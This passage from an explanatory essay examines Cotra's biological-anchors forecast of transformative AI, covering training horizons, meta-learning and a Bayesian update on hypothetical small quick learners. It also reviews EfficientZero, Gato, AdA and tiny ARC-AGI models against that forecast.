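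Cotra also applied the formula to a much smaller model, one that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed that it would need about a tenth of the computing power of a mouse's brain, or 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and at least 3 billion parameters. She set the horizon at one hour, because people need several hours to get good at an unfamiliar game. The total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. (The formula printed in her report has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but her total is correct for 3 billion.) She was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model at that price, since she thought it would not be particularly valuable.

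### Why transformative work might need long episodes

Cotra guessed that models trained on short-horizon tasks could automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour, or make it much more efficient. A customer-service model, for example, could learn mostly by predicting what staff say next on recorded calls, and even a whole call lasts only a few minutes.

But she expected a single model that makes the economy grow ten times faster to need more than this. It would have to replace people across a wide range of jobs, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. In both cases, it would have to learn material outside its training data about as efficiently as a person does.

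The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, is nowhere near that efficient. It adjusts every parameter by the same fixed rule after each batch of examples. OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota needed the equivalent of 7,000 years of play, whereas professional players train for a few years. Cotra observed that researchers had used the method for decades without dramatically reducing the number of examples it needs, and she doubted that anyone would soon design a much better one by hand. She therefore considered meta-learning the most likely route to greater efficiency.

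She then looked at how long good learners took to evolve. Dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep, and crows and octopuses can learn tricks that their ancestors never needed. She thought natural selection had probably improved this ability over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If natural selection took a generation to favor the better of two learners, comparing two models in training might take a similar amount of experience.

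This last step is the weakest in the argument. The length of a generation depends on how long animals take to grow up and breed, but trainers can test a model whenever they like. If a model's skill at learning over an afternoon is a good predictor of its skill at learning over a year, they don't need to run a year-long test. Cotra herself called generation length a "naive" default and said that the real horizon could be much shorter.

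If the long horizon is right, training would look very different from training on text. Cotra imagined a population of models competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes that last several subjective years. A model might also spend a few subjective years (perhaps a few hours of real time) on a theorem or a novel before a person judged the result. Such training would need suitable tasks as well as compute. The AI Futures Project points out that a developer can give a model billions of words to predict, but there aren't a billion video games, and playing that many for ten hours each would take ten billion hours.

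### Can short tasks teach long ones?

The opposing argument is that long tasks mostly consist of short ones. Cotra's example is arithmetic. A large enough model that practises on sums of increasing length will probably learn the rules of arithmetic, because that is the most natural way to get all the sums right, and the rules work for numbers of any length. People also make plans that extend well beyond a generation, although natural selection could hardly have tested people on such plans.

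The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a model needs many new abilities to progress from one-second tasks to day-long ones, but relatively few to progress from year-long tasks to century-long ones. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time. This took skills such as programming, raising money and hiring, together with the ability to learn new skills and choose between them.

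Even if some long practice is unavoidable, there may not be much of it. Cotra imagines a simulated body with many complicated joints that earns a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk takes a lot of data, but the feedback comes at every step. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps for each data point, but the lesson is so simple that a few examples are enough. If N data points last one step and M last 10,000, the average horizon is

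(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million short data points and a hundred long ones, this comes to about two steps.

The average depends heavily on the mix, though. If just 1% of the data points in the table's bottom row had to last a month, the average horizon would be at least seven hours. Cotra also tried a version in which a fixed share of the training data goes to one-second lessons, the same share of the remainder goes to ten-second lessons, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

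Trainers can also reward individual steps instead of waiting for a distant result, much as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth long before the benefit is visible. This works only if the trainers know which steps usually lead to good outcomes.

The order of training matters too. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a four-step task once in 16 attempts, but a sixteen-step task only about once in 65,000, so a trainer who rewards only complete successes will rarely have one to reward. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified version of this problem, that starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them takes exponentially less data than training on the full length from the start. The proof assumes that each extra step adds some difficulty that shorter tasks can't prepare the model for, so the training still has to include long tasks eventually.

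Training on short tasks can transfer poorly to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports that a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, learned to complete four-step tasks perfectly but then managed only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Even when given all the correct earlier steps of a sixteen-step task, the model chose the right action only about half the time after the fourth step. The longer tasks also gave it more accumulated material to keep track of, so their length may not be the only cause. The argument for generalisation is in any case about much larger models with much more varied training.

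Cotra began her research inclined to think that long episodes would account for most of the training compute, and ended it very unsure. Differing intuitions on this point seemed to be an important reason why the people she talked to disagreed about timelines.

### The other anchors as claims about learning

The evolution, genome and lifetime anchors are also based on different assumptions about how much of evolution's meta-learning developers will have to repeat. Natural selection was the outer loop of that meta-learning, and the life of each animal was an inner loop. By Cotra's figures, the outer loop took 10^41 FLOP and a human lifetime takes 10^24, so the search for a good learner used 10^17 times as much computation as one human lifetime.

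The evolution anchor assumes that AI developers have to repeat essentially all of natural selection's search. Cotra describes this as the belief that human designs have saved very little computation compared with simulating natural selection from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. The long-horizon anchor also requires learning episodes that last months or years, but it assumes that modern training methods search more efficiently than natural selection did.

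The genome anchor is based on what evolution produced, a compact description of how to grow a brain that then learns for itself. With one parameter per byte of DNA, Cotra's formula requires about 20 billion data points, compared with 650 trillion for the full-sized network. This smaller data requirement is why the genome anchor's median is close to the medium-horizon anchor's, even though each of its data points lasts years.

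If the genome anchor were right, a model that learns video games quickly should have been cheap to train. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, so Cotra allowed 750 million data points of an hour each, which lowers the cost from $200 million to less than $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build such models, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor. She also told Filan that attempts to have one learning process design another network did not seem to have worked very well.

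The lifetime anchor covers only the inner loop. It assumes that developers can more or less write down the learning method a baby is born with, and then spend computation only on the equivalent of a childhood. Some people had told Cotra that a model with the right curriculum would learn the basics quickly and then take over its own learning, more efficiently than gradient descent could. She gave their judgement some weight but was not persuaded. She thought the anchor was most likely to be right if a transformative model turned out to be at least a thousand times smaller than she expected and learned from data points of one to ten seconds. The other possibility was that a large model would need far less data than any trend suggested.

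Filan asked Cotra whether choosing between the evolution and lifetime anchors was the same as the old dispute in psychology over whether people are born with knowledge or start as blank slates. She thought the two were related, but she had stayed out of that literature because she expected it to be a mess. She pointed out that people might learn nearly all of their behaviour and still have evolved to learn efficiently. A newborn would then know very little, but developers would still have to find its learning method.

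## What would a small model have to do to break the forecast?

If a small, cheaply trained model could pick up unfamiliar work as fast as a person, much of the training compute in Cotra's forecast might be unnecessary. Cotra and Karnofsky have each described such a result in general terms. Cotra named long puzzle games, mastered on much less compute than she expected, as something that would change her mind. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that a breakthrough in designing algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could produce AI that does almost everything a human brain can without the massive trial and error that the method assumes. Neither remark settles how small the model has to be or what it has to learn. Cotra's formula implies a more exact test, though this is a reconstruction from her assumptions and not something that she or Karnofsky proposed. The model would have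 to meet five conditions:

- It is far smaller than a brain.
- Its training used far less compute than the formula requires for a model of its size with a horizon of hours or months.
- It learns tasks that are new to it and slow to give feedback.
- It needs about as few attempts as a person does.
- It performs clearly better than the trend for models of its size and date.

Even then, Cotra's framework would remain usable. A commenter under *Draft report on AI timelines* compared it to a climate model and argued that it assumes very little. Someone who thinks that data is scarcer than compute can raise the estimate of what training requires, and someone impressed by a small model can lower it. The small model would break only the forecast itself, meaning the weights Cotra chose in 2020 and the resulting median of 2052.

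### Size and training compute

The model has to be small because the forecast already allows for large models that learn quickly. Cotra expected a transformative model to use about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, or roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. At the same ratio, a model with a billion parameters would use about 3 × 10^10 FLOP per subjective second, 300,000 times less than the transformative model and 30,000 times less than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

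Parameter count alone can be misleading. Cotra gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which learned values for things like a safe king or an advantage in space but used a lot of computation for each move. A small network that runs for days before every decision would be similar. GShard, a Google language model, instead has a huge number of parameters but uses only a small fraction of them at a time. A convincing small model would have few parameters and use little computation per subjective second.

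Low training compute is harder to define. Every model in 2020 had used far less than the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP, so falling below that figure would not by itself break the forecast. It is more useful to compare a small model's training compute with what the formula requires for a model of the same size. For a billion parameters, the formula gives about 27 billion data points, and the total compute then depends on the horizon.

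| Training horizon | Training compute for a billion parameters | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 9 × 10^20 FLOP | $9,000 |
| One hour | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | $32 million |
| One month | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | $23 billion |

If someone spends $9,000 training such a model, and it can then learn tasks in which useful feedback takes an hour to arrive, the training will have cost 1/3,600 of what the formula predicts.

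The compute total should include any automated search for the training method. If a program tried thousands of learning rules on other networks and kept the best one, it performed part of the outer loop, and leaving out its compute would understate how much the small model required.

### Unfamiliar tasks and few attempts

A small model that does short tasks well does not contradict the forecast, because Cotra expected such models to be useful. When she finished her report in July 2020, programmers could already use TabNine, a tool that suggests the next piece of code. TabNine used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained further on about two million files. Microsoft had a similar service that used a model with only 370 million parameters. Cotra expected short-horizon training to produce models that could book appointments, track down citations and take orders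 at drive-throughs, and possibly robots that tie knots and fold things in factories.

The task therefore has to make the model wait for feedback. In the afternoon board game, each round lasts a little under an hour, and the player may not find out until the end whether her plan was any good. This puts the game in the medium-horizon range. A direct test of the long-horizon anchor would require a model to learn something that takes a person weeks or months, such as a trade. The experimenters can't break the task into steps and reward each one, because that would supply the judgement the model is supposed to learn.

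The tasks should be new because memory is easily mistaken for learning. A model trained on much of the internet may get through an adventure game in a few attempts because its training data covered what keys and ropes are for, while a model without that background needs thousands. People also know about keys before they play, so some background knowledge is fair, but the rules that determine success should be ones that could not have been in the model's training data. A game invented after training ended is a safer test than an old one, unless it is a variation on a familiar design.

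The limit on attempts rules out results that Cotra had already taken into account. By 2020, models had mastered long strategy games with thousands of years of practice. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* explains why the amount of practice matters economically. It describes a dinner at which a biologist said her job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. The essay responds that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their jobs. If a model needs thousands of labelled slides to identify macrophages and thousands of examples of every other duty, it may not be worth training for any of them.

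Learning from a few attempts is not enough on its own either, since honeybees can do it. In one experiment, bees learned to fly to the picture that matched a sample, after about 80 rewarded visits each over three days. When shown new pictures, the bees picked the one from the same category as the sample, such as landscapes or plant stems, about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A bee's brain has around a million neurons and performs perhaps 10^10 FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of the human figure. Quick learning of short tasks evolved in a brain this small, but no insect learns a trade. A small model that learns short tasks quickly may be no closer to learning one.

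### The trend for a model's size and date

Models of a fixed size improve over time as training methods improve, so a small model's success means little without its date. A forecaster needs to take the scores of earlier models of several sizes on the same kind of task and project them forward to the date of the new result. Ideally, the forecaster writes down the projection before the test, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a result was surprising.

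The gap would also have to be larger than ordinary progress would produce. Cotra assumed that the compute requirement for the medium-horizon anchor would halve every two years, an eightfold reduction in six years. At the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition, one halving every 16 months, the reduction would be about 23-fold. A small model that needed a tenth of the compute implied by Cotra's 2020 formula would therefore have been unremarkable by 2026. If requirements halved every six months, six years of ordinary progress would cut them about 4,000-fold, more than the difference between a one-second and a one-hour horizon.

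### How far the weights would move

If a model meets all five conditions, a forecaster who wants to revise the weights must estimate a likelihood for each anchor, which is the chance that someone would have produced such a model by now if that anchor were right. The forecaster then multiplies each weight by its likelihood and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The likelihoods in this table are illustrative, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

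| Anchor | Weight before | Illustrative likelihood | Weight × likelihood | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 24% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 57% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 14% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| Genome | 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 2% |
| Evolution | 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1% |
| None of these | 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1% |

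The lifetime anchor has the highest likelihood, 0.5, because it assumes that developers can more or less write down a baby's method of learning, and a method that good should also work in a small model. The likelihood is no higher because developers might not have found the method yet. If the short-horizon anchor is right, practice on short tasks is enough to produce a good learner, but perhaps only in models much larger than this one, so its likelihood is 0.3. The medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors assume that learning from slow feedback takes a lot of compute, so a model that managed it with little compute would be a surprise. The long-horizon anchor's very low likelihood makes sense only if some of the tasks take a person weeks.

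Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the new weights, so a forecaster who thought the result equally likely under every anchor would keep the same weights. In the table, the result is 30 times as likely under the short-horizon anchor as under the long-horizon one. Cotra weighted the short horizon over the long one by 4 to 3, and the update multiplies that ratio by 30, making it 40 to 1.

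The genome anchor's likelihood of 0.02 is the easiest to dispute. Cotra thought a quick learner of video games would take little computation to train if this anchor were right, which suggests that a small, quick learner would be fairly good evidence for it. The likelihood is low because the anchor also assumes that a transformative model uses as much computation per second as a large network and waits years for feedback. Raising the likelihood to 0.3 gives the genome anchor 22% of the new weight and cuts the short-horizon anchor's share to 45%. The long-horizon anchor still gets about 1%.

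With the weights in the table, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together hold about four-fifths of the probability, so the forecast depends mostly on when a project could afford the short-horizon anchor's median, which starts at 10^31 FLOP and falls with algorithmic progress. Under Cotra's assumptions this happens in about 2036, when a budget of roughly $30 billion buys 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP and the median has fallen to the same figure. The median date for transformative AI would probably also be near 2036, some fifteen years earlier than in the original forecast.

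### Lower estimates within each anchor

This update changes which anchor a forecaster believes, but the short-horizon estimate is still 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods. A small model might also be a reason to lower the estimates themselves, but that needs different evidence.

A small image-recognition network can sort pictures at least as accurately as honeybees sorted pictures of roughly similar difficulty, using about 2 × 10^7 FLOP per picture. A bee uses perhaps 2 × 10^10 FLOP on the same choice, a thousand times as much. Taken at face value, this suggests that a transformative model could run on a thousandth of the human brain's computing power, or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second instead of Cotra's 10^16.

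In the formula, that reduction cuts the training compute for each neural-network anchor by a factor of about 16 million, because a smaller model has fewer parameters and needs less data. The compute for the genome anchor falls only ten-thousandfold, because its parameter count comes from the size of human DNA. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't change, since neither depends on model size. The median date moves from about 2050 to about 2035, even though every anchor keeps its weight.

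The bee comparison has two problems. Bees use their eyes to judge distance and detect movement as well as to recognise things, while the network was trained only to classify pictures. The bees also saw the pictures from so far away that each one was a blur about 20 pixels across. A more cautious reading that allows for these problems moves the median only to about 2045.

How a small model was trained can help show whether a forecaster should move weight between the anchors or lower the estimate within every neural-network anchor. Making both changes in full because of a single result would count it twice. If the model practised only on short tasks and then coped with long ones, the horizon was shorter than expected, and weight should move between the anchors. If it practised on long tasks but needed far fewer of them than the formula predicts, the formula overstates the number of data points,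 and the estimate within every neural-network anchor should fall.

### Other explanations for an apparent success

A small model might seem to meet the conditions for reasons that have little to do with how much compute it takes to train a good learner. The simplest reason is that its tasks are too similar. Researchers often generate thousands of practice games with a single program, so the games share regularities that the program's designers may not have noticed. A network can learn to exploit these regularities and adapt to each new game in minutes, but fail at games from other sources. Real-world data is harder to exploit in this way because it varies in many ways at once. Researchers can check for this problem by testing the model on several unrelated kinds of task, all designed by people who had no part in its training.

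A larger model may also have done most of the learning. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute. It might train on 10^21 FLOP when the larger model took 10^25. This can also happen without a large language model. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that can play many video games and control a robot, learned partly from recordings of other agents that had already learned by trial and error.

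A distilled model could still be informative, even though its training compute doesn't include what was used to train the larger model it learned from. If a billion-parameter model can learn a new trade in a month, then a model of that size is big enough to hold the ability, whether or not it was distilled. This would be a reason to lower Cotra's figure of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. It would not show that the ability can first be developed with little compute, because someone had to train the larger model, and the date of transformative AI depends on when somebody can afford to do that.

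Ordinary algorithmic progress could also produce a surprisingly good small model, particularly if forecasters have set the trend too low. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Models could therefore beat her projections for years without any advance in meta-learning. One way to tell the difference is to compare how much the compute needed to learn fast and slow tasks has fallen. If it has fallen by the same factor for both, training has become more efficient. The horizon has changed if slow tasks need much less compute than before and fast ones do not.

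Finally, the method may work only in small models. A system carefully designed for one kind of problem tends to beat a general network trained end to end when data and compute are limited, but the general network usually catches up when it has enough of both. Such a design could put a small model far above the trend for its size without helping a model a million times larger. Developers can test for this by training the same design at several sizes, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3, and checking whether the advantage lasts. Even if it held steady from ten million to a billion parameters, extending it to Cotra's 3 × 10^14 would be a long extrapolation.

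These possibilities weaken the update considerably unless the experimenters can rule them out. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that one of them would produce an apparent success whichever anchor is right. The probability of the short-horizon anchor then rises from 20% to only 31%, instead of 57%, and the probability of the long-horizon anchor falls to 11% instead of 1%.

### Why the absence of a result is weak evidence

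Although a success would be strong evidence for early dates, its absence would be only weak evidence for late ones. The same likelihoods imply only about an 11% chance of seeing a success, so a forecaster should expect not to see one. Without one, the weight on the short-horizon anchor falls from 20% to 16%, and the weight on the long-horizon anchor rises from 15% to 17%. The lifetime anchor loses the largest share of its weight, dropping from 5% to 3%.

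Even these small changes assume that people have made a serious attempt. As of 2020, nobody had spent the $200 million that Cotra thought a quick learner of video games would cost. Companies that can afford large experiments have good commercial reasons to spend on large models instead. If there were only a one-in-five chance that anyone had tried properly, each likelihood of a success would be a fifth as high, and the absence of one would lower the short-horizon anchor only from 20% to 19%.

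Large models might also succeed where small ones fail. The short-horizon anchor describes a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the ability to apply what was learned on short tasks to long ones might appear only in models much larger than a cheap experiment can train. GPT-3 gained more from the examples in its input than its smaller versions did.

Cotra treated the absence of transformative AI as evidence when she reduced the probability of training requirements that companies could already afford. This reasoning is strongest if money is the only obstacle. If a better learning method is missing, companies could have had enough compute for years without knowing how to use it. By 2022, after large language models had begun to learn tasks from a few examples, some readers who had accepted her reduction for the lifetime anchor thought it should be smaller, or dropped it altogether.

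## Has any small model done it?

None of the best-known candidates meets all five conditions. All of them are small, some took little compute to train, and one learns new tasks in about as many attempts as a person, but none meets the condition on slow feedback. Cotra's short horizon extends to about 17 minutes, and these models mostly learned games with frequent rewards, or puzzles and games that people usually finish in less than ten minutes.

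### Two hours of Atari

EfficientZero is a program that learns to play old Atari video games. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, let it make 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, which takes about two hours of play per game. The people they compared it with had also practised for about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the human player scores 100%, EfficientZero's mean score was 194% and its median was 109%, and it beat the human score in 14 games. DQN, an earlier program from DeepMind, needed 500 times as much play, or about 925 hours per game, to reach a similar level.

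EfficientZero modifies MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict how a game will respond to its moves, then plans by searching through imagined sequences of moves. MuZero learns from only a few numbers per move, such as the reward, and two hours of play does not supply enough of them. Ye and colleagues added a much richer signal by training the network to predict its own internal description of the next screen. Training compares this prediction with the description the network computes once the screen appears, which gives it at least several hundred numbers to learn from at every move. Without this change, the mean score fell from 194% to 88%. Two smaller changes dealt with errors in predicting the exact moment of a reward and with outdated records of earlier play.

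EfficientZero's scores vary widely between games. Breakout and Demon Attack account for about two-fifths of its mean score. It stayed below 10% of the human level in Seaquest, Frostbite and Alien. In Private Eye, a detective game in which rewards are far apart, it scored 97 points, while the human player scored 69,571. A program that does badly when rewards are rare is unlikely to learn well from slow feedback.

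EfficientZero also uses a learning method that people wrote, not one produced by meta-learning. Ye and colleagues trained a new network for every game, so practice at one game did not help with the next. This makes the result most relevant to the lifetime anchor, and it is mild evidence against Cotra's doubt that anyone would soon design a much more efficient method by hand.

A few days after the paper came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects abrupt jumps in AI capability, told Paul Christiano that the result seemed to contradict Christiano's expectation of steady progress. Yudkowsky thought percentage scores were a bad way to measure the improvement, and wanted to know how much more play the previous best method would have needed to catch up. The writer Gwern guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much.

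Christiano suspected that the true figure was higher, but he did not find even a fourfold gain very surprising. He roughly guessed that the methods had improved fourfold, then twofold, then fourfold in successive years. The record for learning from so little play had never belonged to MuZero. It was held by SPR, a program from a smaller academic group, with a mean of 70%. SPR predicted its own future internal descriptions but did not plan by searching. EfficientZero combined this kind of prediction with the search used by MuZero, which had learned mainly from rewards, and he thought a specialist would have expected the combination to work well. He counted about eight games, though, in which the gain clearly outpaced earlier progress.

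Christiano also pointed out that few people had worked on the problem, because learning Atari games in two hours has almost no commercial value. He argued that jumps are common in neglected areas and become rarer as more money is at stake. Yudkowsky replied that the work leading to transformative AI might also come from a neglected area. Christiano had the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether EfficientZero was above trend, since the trend was already steep and the component techniques were known. The result still counts as a partial success on this condition.

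The comparison with people is less informative than it looks. Christiano thought most of what a program learns in those two hours is how to make sense of the screen, which a person can already do before playing. EfficientZero starts without that knowledge, which makes its efficiency more impressive, but it does not learn the games the way a person does. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control, such as setting the force on a robot's joints.

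### Gato and the demand for shorter timelines

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind network with about 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 604 tasks, including playing video games, controlling a robot arm, captioning images and holding simple conversations. They converted all the data into sequences of tokens, as if it were text, and trained the network to predict the next word or action. Specialist programs had generated most of the game and robot data, and the researchers kept only the attempts that scored at least 80% of what the specialist could achieve.

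Gato's training run had a million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of GPT-3's training compute. Although small, this is about three times what Cotra's formula gives for a model of this size with a one-second horizon, even without counting the compute used to train the specialists.

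Gato reached over half the specialist's score on more than 450 of its training tasks, and it matched or beat the average person in 23 Atari games. These results show how many skills one small network can hold. To test whether it could learn new tasks, Reed and colleagues kept four out of the training data. They wanted to show Gato a demonstration and have it continue from there, but its input was too short to hold a useful one. Instead they trained it further on demonstrations of each new task (fine-tuning).

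They ran this test on a version with 364 million parameters. Its earlier training helped it learn to balance a pole, assemble a simulated object and collect apples in a 3D world. It did not help with the Atari game Boxing, where a network that started from random parameters seemed to learn better. The researchers suspected that Boxing looked too different from the training data.

The tests on a real robot arm show most clearly how many examples Gato needed. In training, the arm had always stacked a red block on a blue one. To teach it to put the blue block on a green one, the researchers recorded 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes, and added some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network without the earlier training succeeded in one attempt out of 200. A person who had been stacking red on blue would need only to hear the new instruction. Ten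 demonstrations were enough for Gato to match the specialist when the goal stayed the same and only the shapes of the blocks were unfamiliar.

*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) later concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from handling so many kinds of task in one network. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) described a later DeepMind agent for robot arms that could adapt to a new task using 100 to 1,000 examples. The agent adapted more efficiently as its training data became larger and more varied, which suggests some meta-learning. It still needed far more examples than a person would.

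When Gato appeared in May 2022, some readers of AI forums thought it should shorten people's timelines, and pressed others to explain why theirs had not changed. One researcher, who had adopted Cotra's dates when her report came out, replied that how a forecaster should react to a result depends on what the forecaster had expected. Another participant agreed that Gato was no reason to revise the anchors, arguing that good performance on many short tasks is consistent with all of them. This person thought forecasters should look for skill at short tasks that carries over to much longer ones with unexpectedly little further training.

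Gato did not show that a small model can learn quickly. Each of its attempts at stacking blocks lasted 20 seconds, and it learned new tasks by imitating many successful examples. The people who did not change their forecasts because of this result were right.

### Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's next attempt used meta-learning explicitly. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), its Adaptive Agents Team trained a network called Adaptive Agent, or AdA, to work out the rules of unfamiliar small worlds by trial and error. The main version has 353 million parameters.

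The worlds are three-dimensional rooms and landscapes containing coloured blocks, balls and pyramids. Each has its own rules, often hidden from the player, about what happens when objects meet. In one task, the player has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. Bringing the right two objects together creates one, while combining the wrong two destroys objects the player needs. AdA tries combinations on its first attempts. Once it has found the right one, it goes straight to those objects and gets quicker at combining them.

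The outer loop drew on a pool of 25 billion such tasks and concentrated on those at the edge of what the network could do. During training, AdA had up to six attempts at a task, of 10 to 40 seconds each. As in RL², its parameters stayed fixed between attempts at a task, and it learned by remembering the earlier ones. Training ran for 100 billion steps, or at least a century of experience, and took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, based on the team's figures for compute per step.

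The team tested AdA on 30 hand-designed tasks that were not in its training pool. A hundred people took the same tests after practising on 23 other tasks to get used to the controls. AdA and the people improved at about the same rate over successive attempts. Some players complained of a lag that may have lowered their scores, but the comparison does not depend much on the exact scores, because AdA's rose at least as steeply as the players' did.

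AdA comes closer than any other candidate to the quick learner that Cotra had in mind, and it meets the condition on attempts. Whether its tasks were new is harder to judge. The test worlds combined rules in new ways, but they used the same shapes, colours and kinds of rule as the training worlds, which a single program had generated. One test required the player to push two objects together with a third, because touching either of the two directly would destroy it. People could do this, but AdA could not. Using one object as a tool was extremely rare in its training worlds.

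AdA's training compute is close to what Cotra's forecast would predict. If a typical data point is three or four attempts of about 25 seconds each, the training horizon is around a minute and a half. For 353 million parameters, her formula then gives about 10^22 FLOP, roughly six times what DeepMind used. The formula is too rough for a sixfold gap to mean much, and training methods had had three years to improve. Her estimate for a model that learns video games as fast as a person was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times AdA's total, but it assumed a larger model and a horizon of one hour.

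AdA therefore shows that meta-learning works on short-horizon tasks with roughly the predicted amount of compute. People who favoured the medium-horizon anchor could have expected this as readily as those who favoured the short-horizon one, so it barely changes the anchors' relative weights. It does count against Karnofsky's impression in 2021 that explicit meta-learning had had no great successes.

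The team also trained networks of seven sizes, from 41 million to 533 million parameters. Larger networks did better after the same number of training steps, and their advantage grew when they had more attempts to learn from. This fits the idea that quick learning needs a large model. But at equal compute, counting the compute used for acting as well as learning, a network with 141 million parameters did best, so a bigger model is not always better when compute is limited.

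### Tiny models and coloured grids

The candidates of 2025 are much smaller. Their main test was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle usually shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in 2025.

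Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a network with 27 million parameters and trained it on about a thousand puzzles and no text. The network has two parts that run repeatedly, one updating quickly and the other slowly, and it makes several passes over its answer. It solved 40.3% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a public test set. In their comparison, two far larger models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, scored 34.5% and 21.2%.

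In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) then replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won ARC Prize's top research award in 2025. A follow-up study, *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), describes the earlier 27-million-parameter model as a challenge to the belief that reasoning requires massive scale.

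But neither model learns a new puzzle the way a person does. Wang and colleagues included the example pairs from the test puzzles in the training data, leaving out only the final answers. The benchmark's rules allow this, but it means the slow outer loop had already worked on every test puzzle. Each puzzle also had its own label, whose meaning the network learned during training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the Tiny Recursive Model solved no puzzles when given a blank or random label instead of the correct one. The model cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training.

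Both models also solve up to a thousand altered copies of each puzzle, with the grids rotated, flipped or recoloured, and submit the two most common answers. This voting added almost 11 percentage points to the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy. The same analysis found that the model reached most of its final accuracy after the first round of revising its answer, so the repeated reasoning it is named for contributed less at test time than its design suggests.

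ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reached similar conclusions about the larger model. According to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of that work, the model scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. An ordinary network of about the same size did almost as well when it could also refine its answers repeatedly. Practice on other puzzles helped only a little, and most of the score came from training on the test puzzles' own examples. An independent rerun, in the blog post *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, reproduced the published ARC-AGI-1 score but got 0% on ARC-AGI-2.

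There are also signs that the model's grasp of its puzzles is shallow. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that the model could fail a puzzle with only one empty cell, a mistake that a person who could solve the hard version would not make.

CompressARC, an even smaller network covered in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), has 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle's examples, with no earlier training. It solves about 20% of the public test set. No outer loop prepared it, but its designers built in a good deal of knowledge about grids, colours and symmetry. In the first ARC contest, in 2020, a hand-written search program that did no learning scored 17%. Evidently people can design much of the skill these puzzles require into a system, which is much harder to do for an open-ended job.

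The low cost of training these models is also consistent with Cotra's formula, which gives about $400 at 2020 prices for 27 million parameters and a data point that lasts 30 seconds. The cost of training a model this small would contradict her estimate only if the model learned a task whose data points last much longer than a grid puzzle's.

The tiny models score well above trend for their size, but not for their release date. Before either appeared, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) listed scores on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles of 53% for OpenAI's o3 and 56% for a specialised system from the 2024 contest. A system built on the language model Grok-4 later reached 79.6%, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) discusses at least seven designs related to the tiny models, but these mostly change how a network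 repeats its steps or settles on an answer, and do not turn it into a general learner.

### Models that keep learning after training

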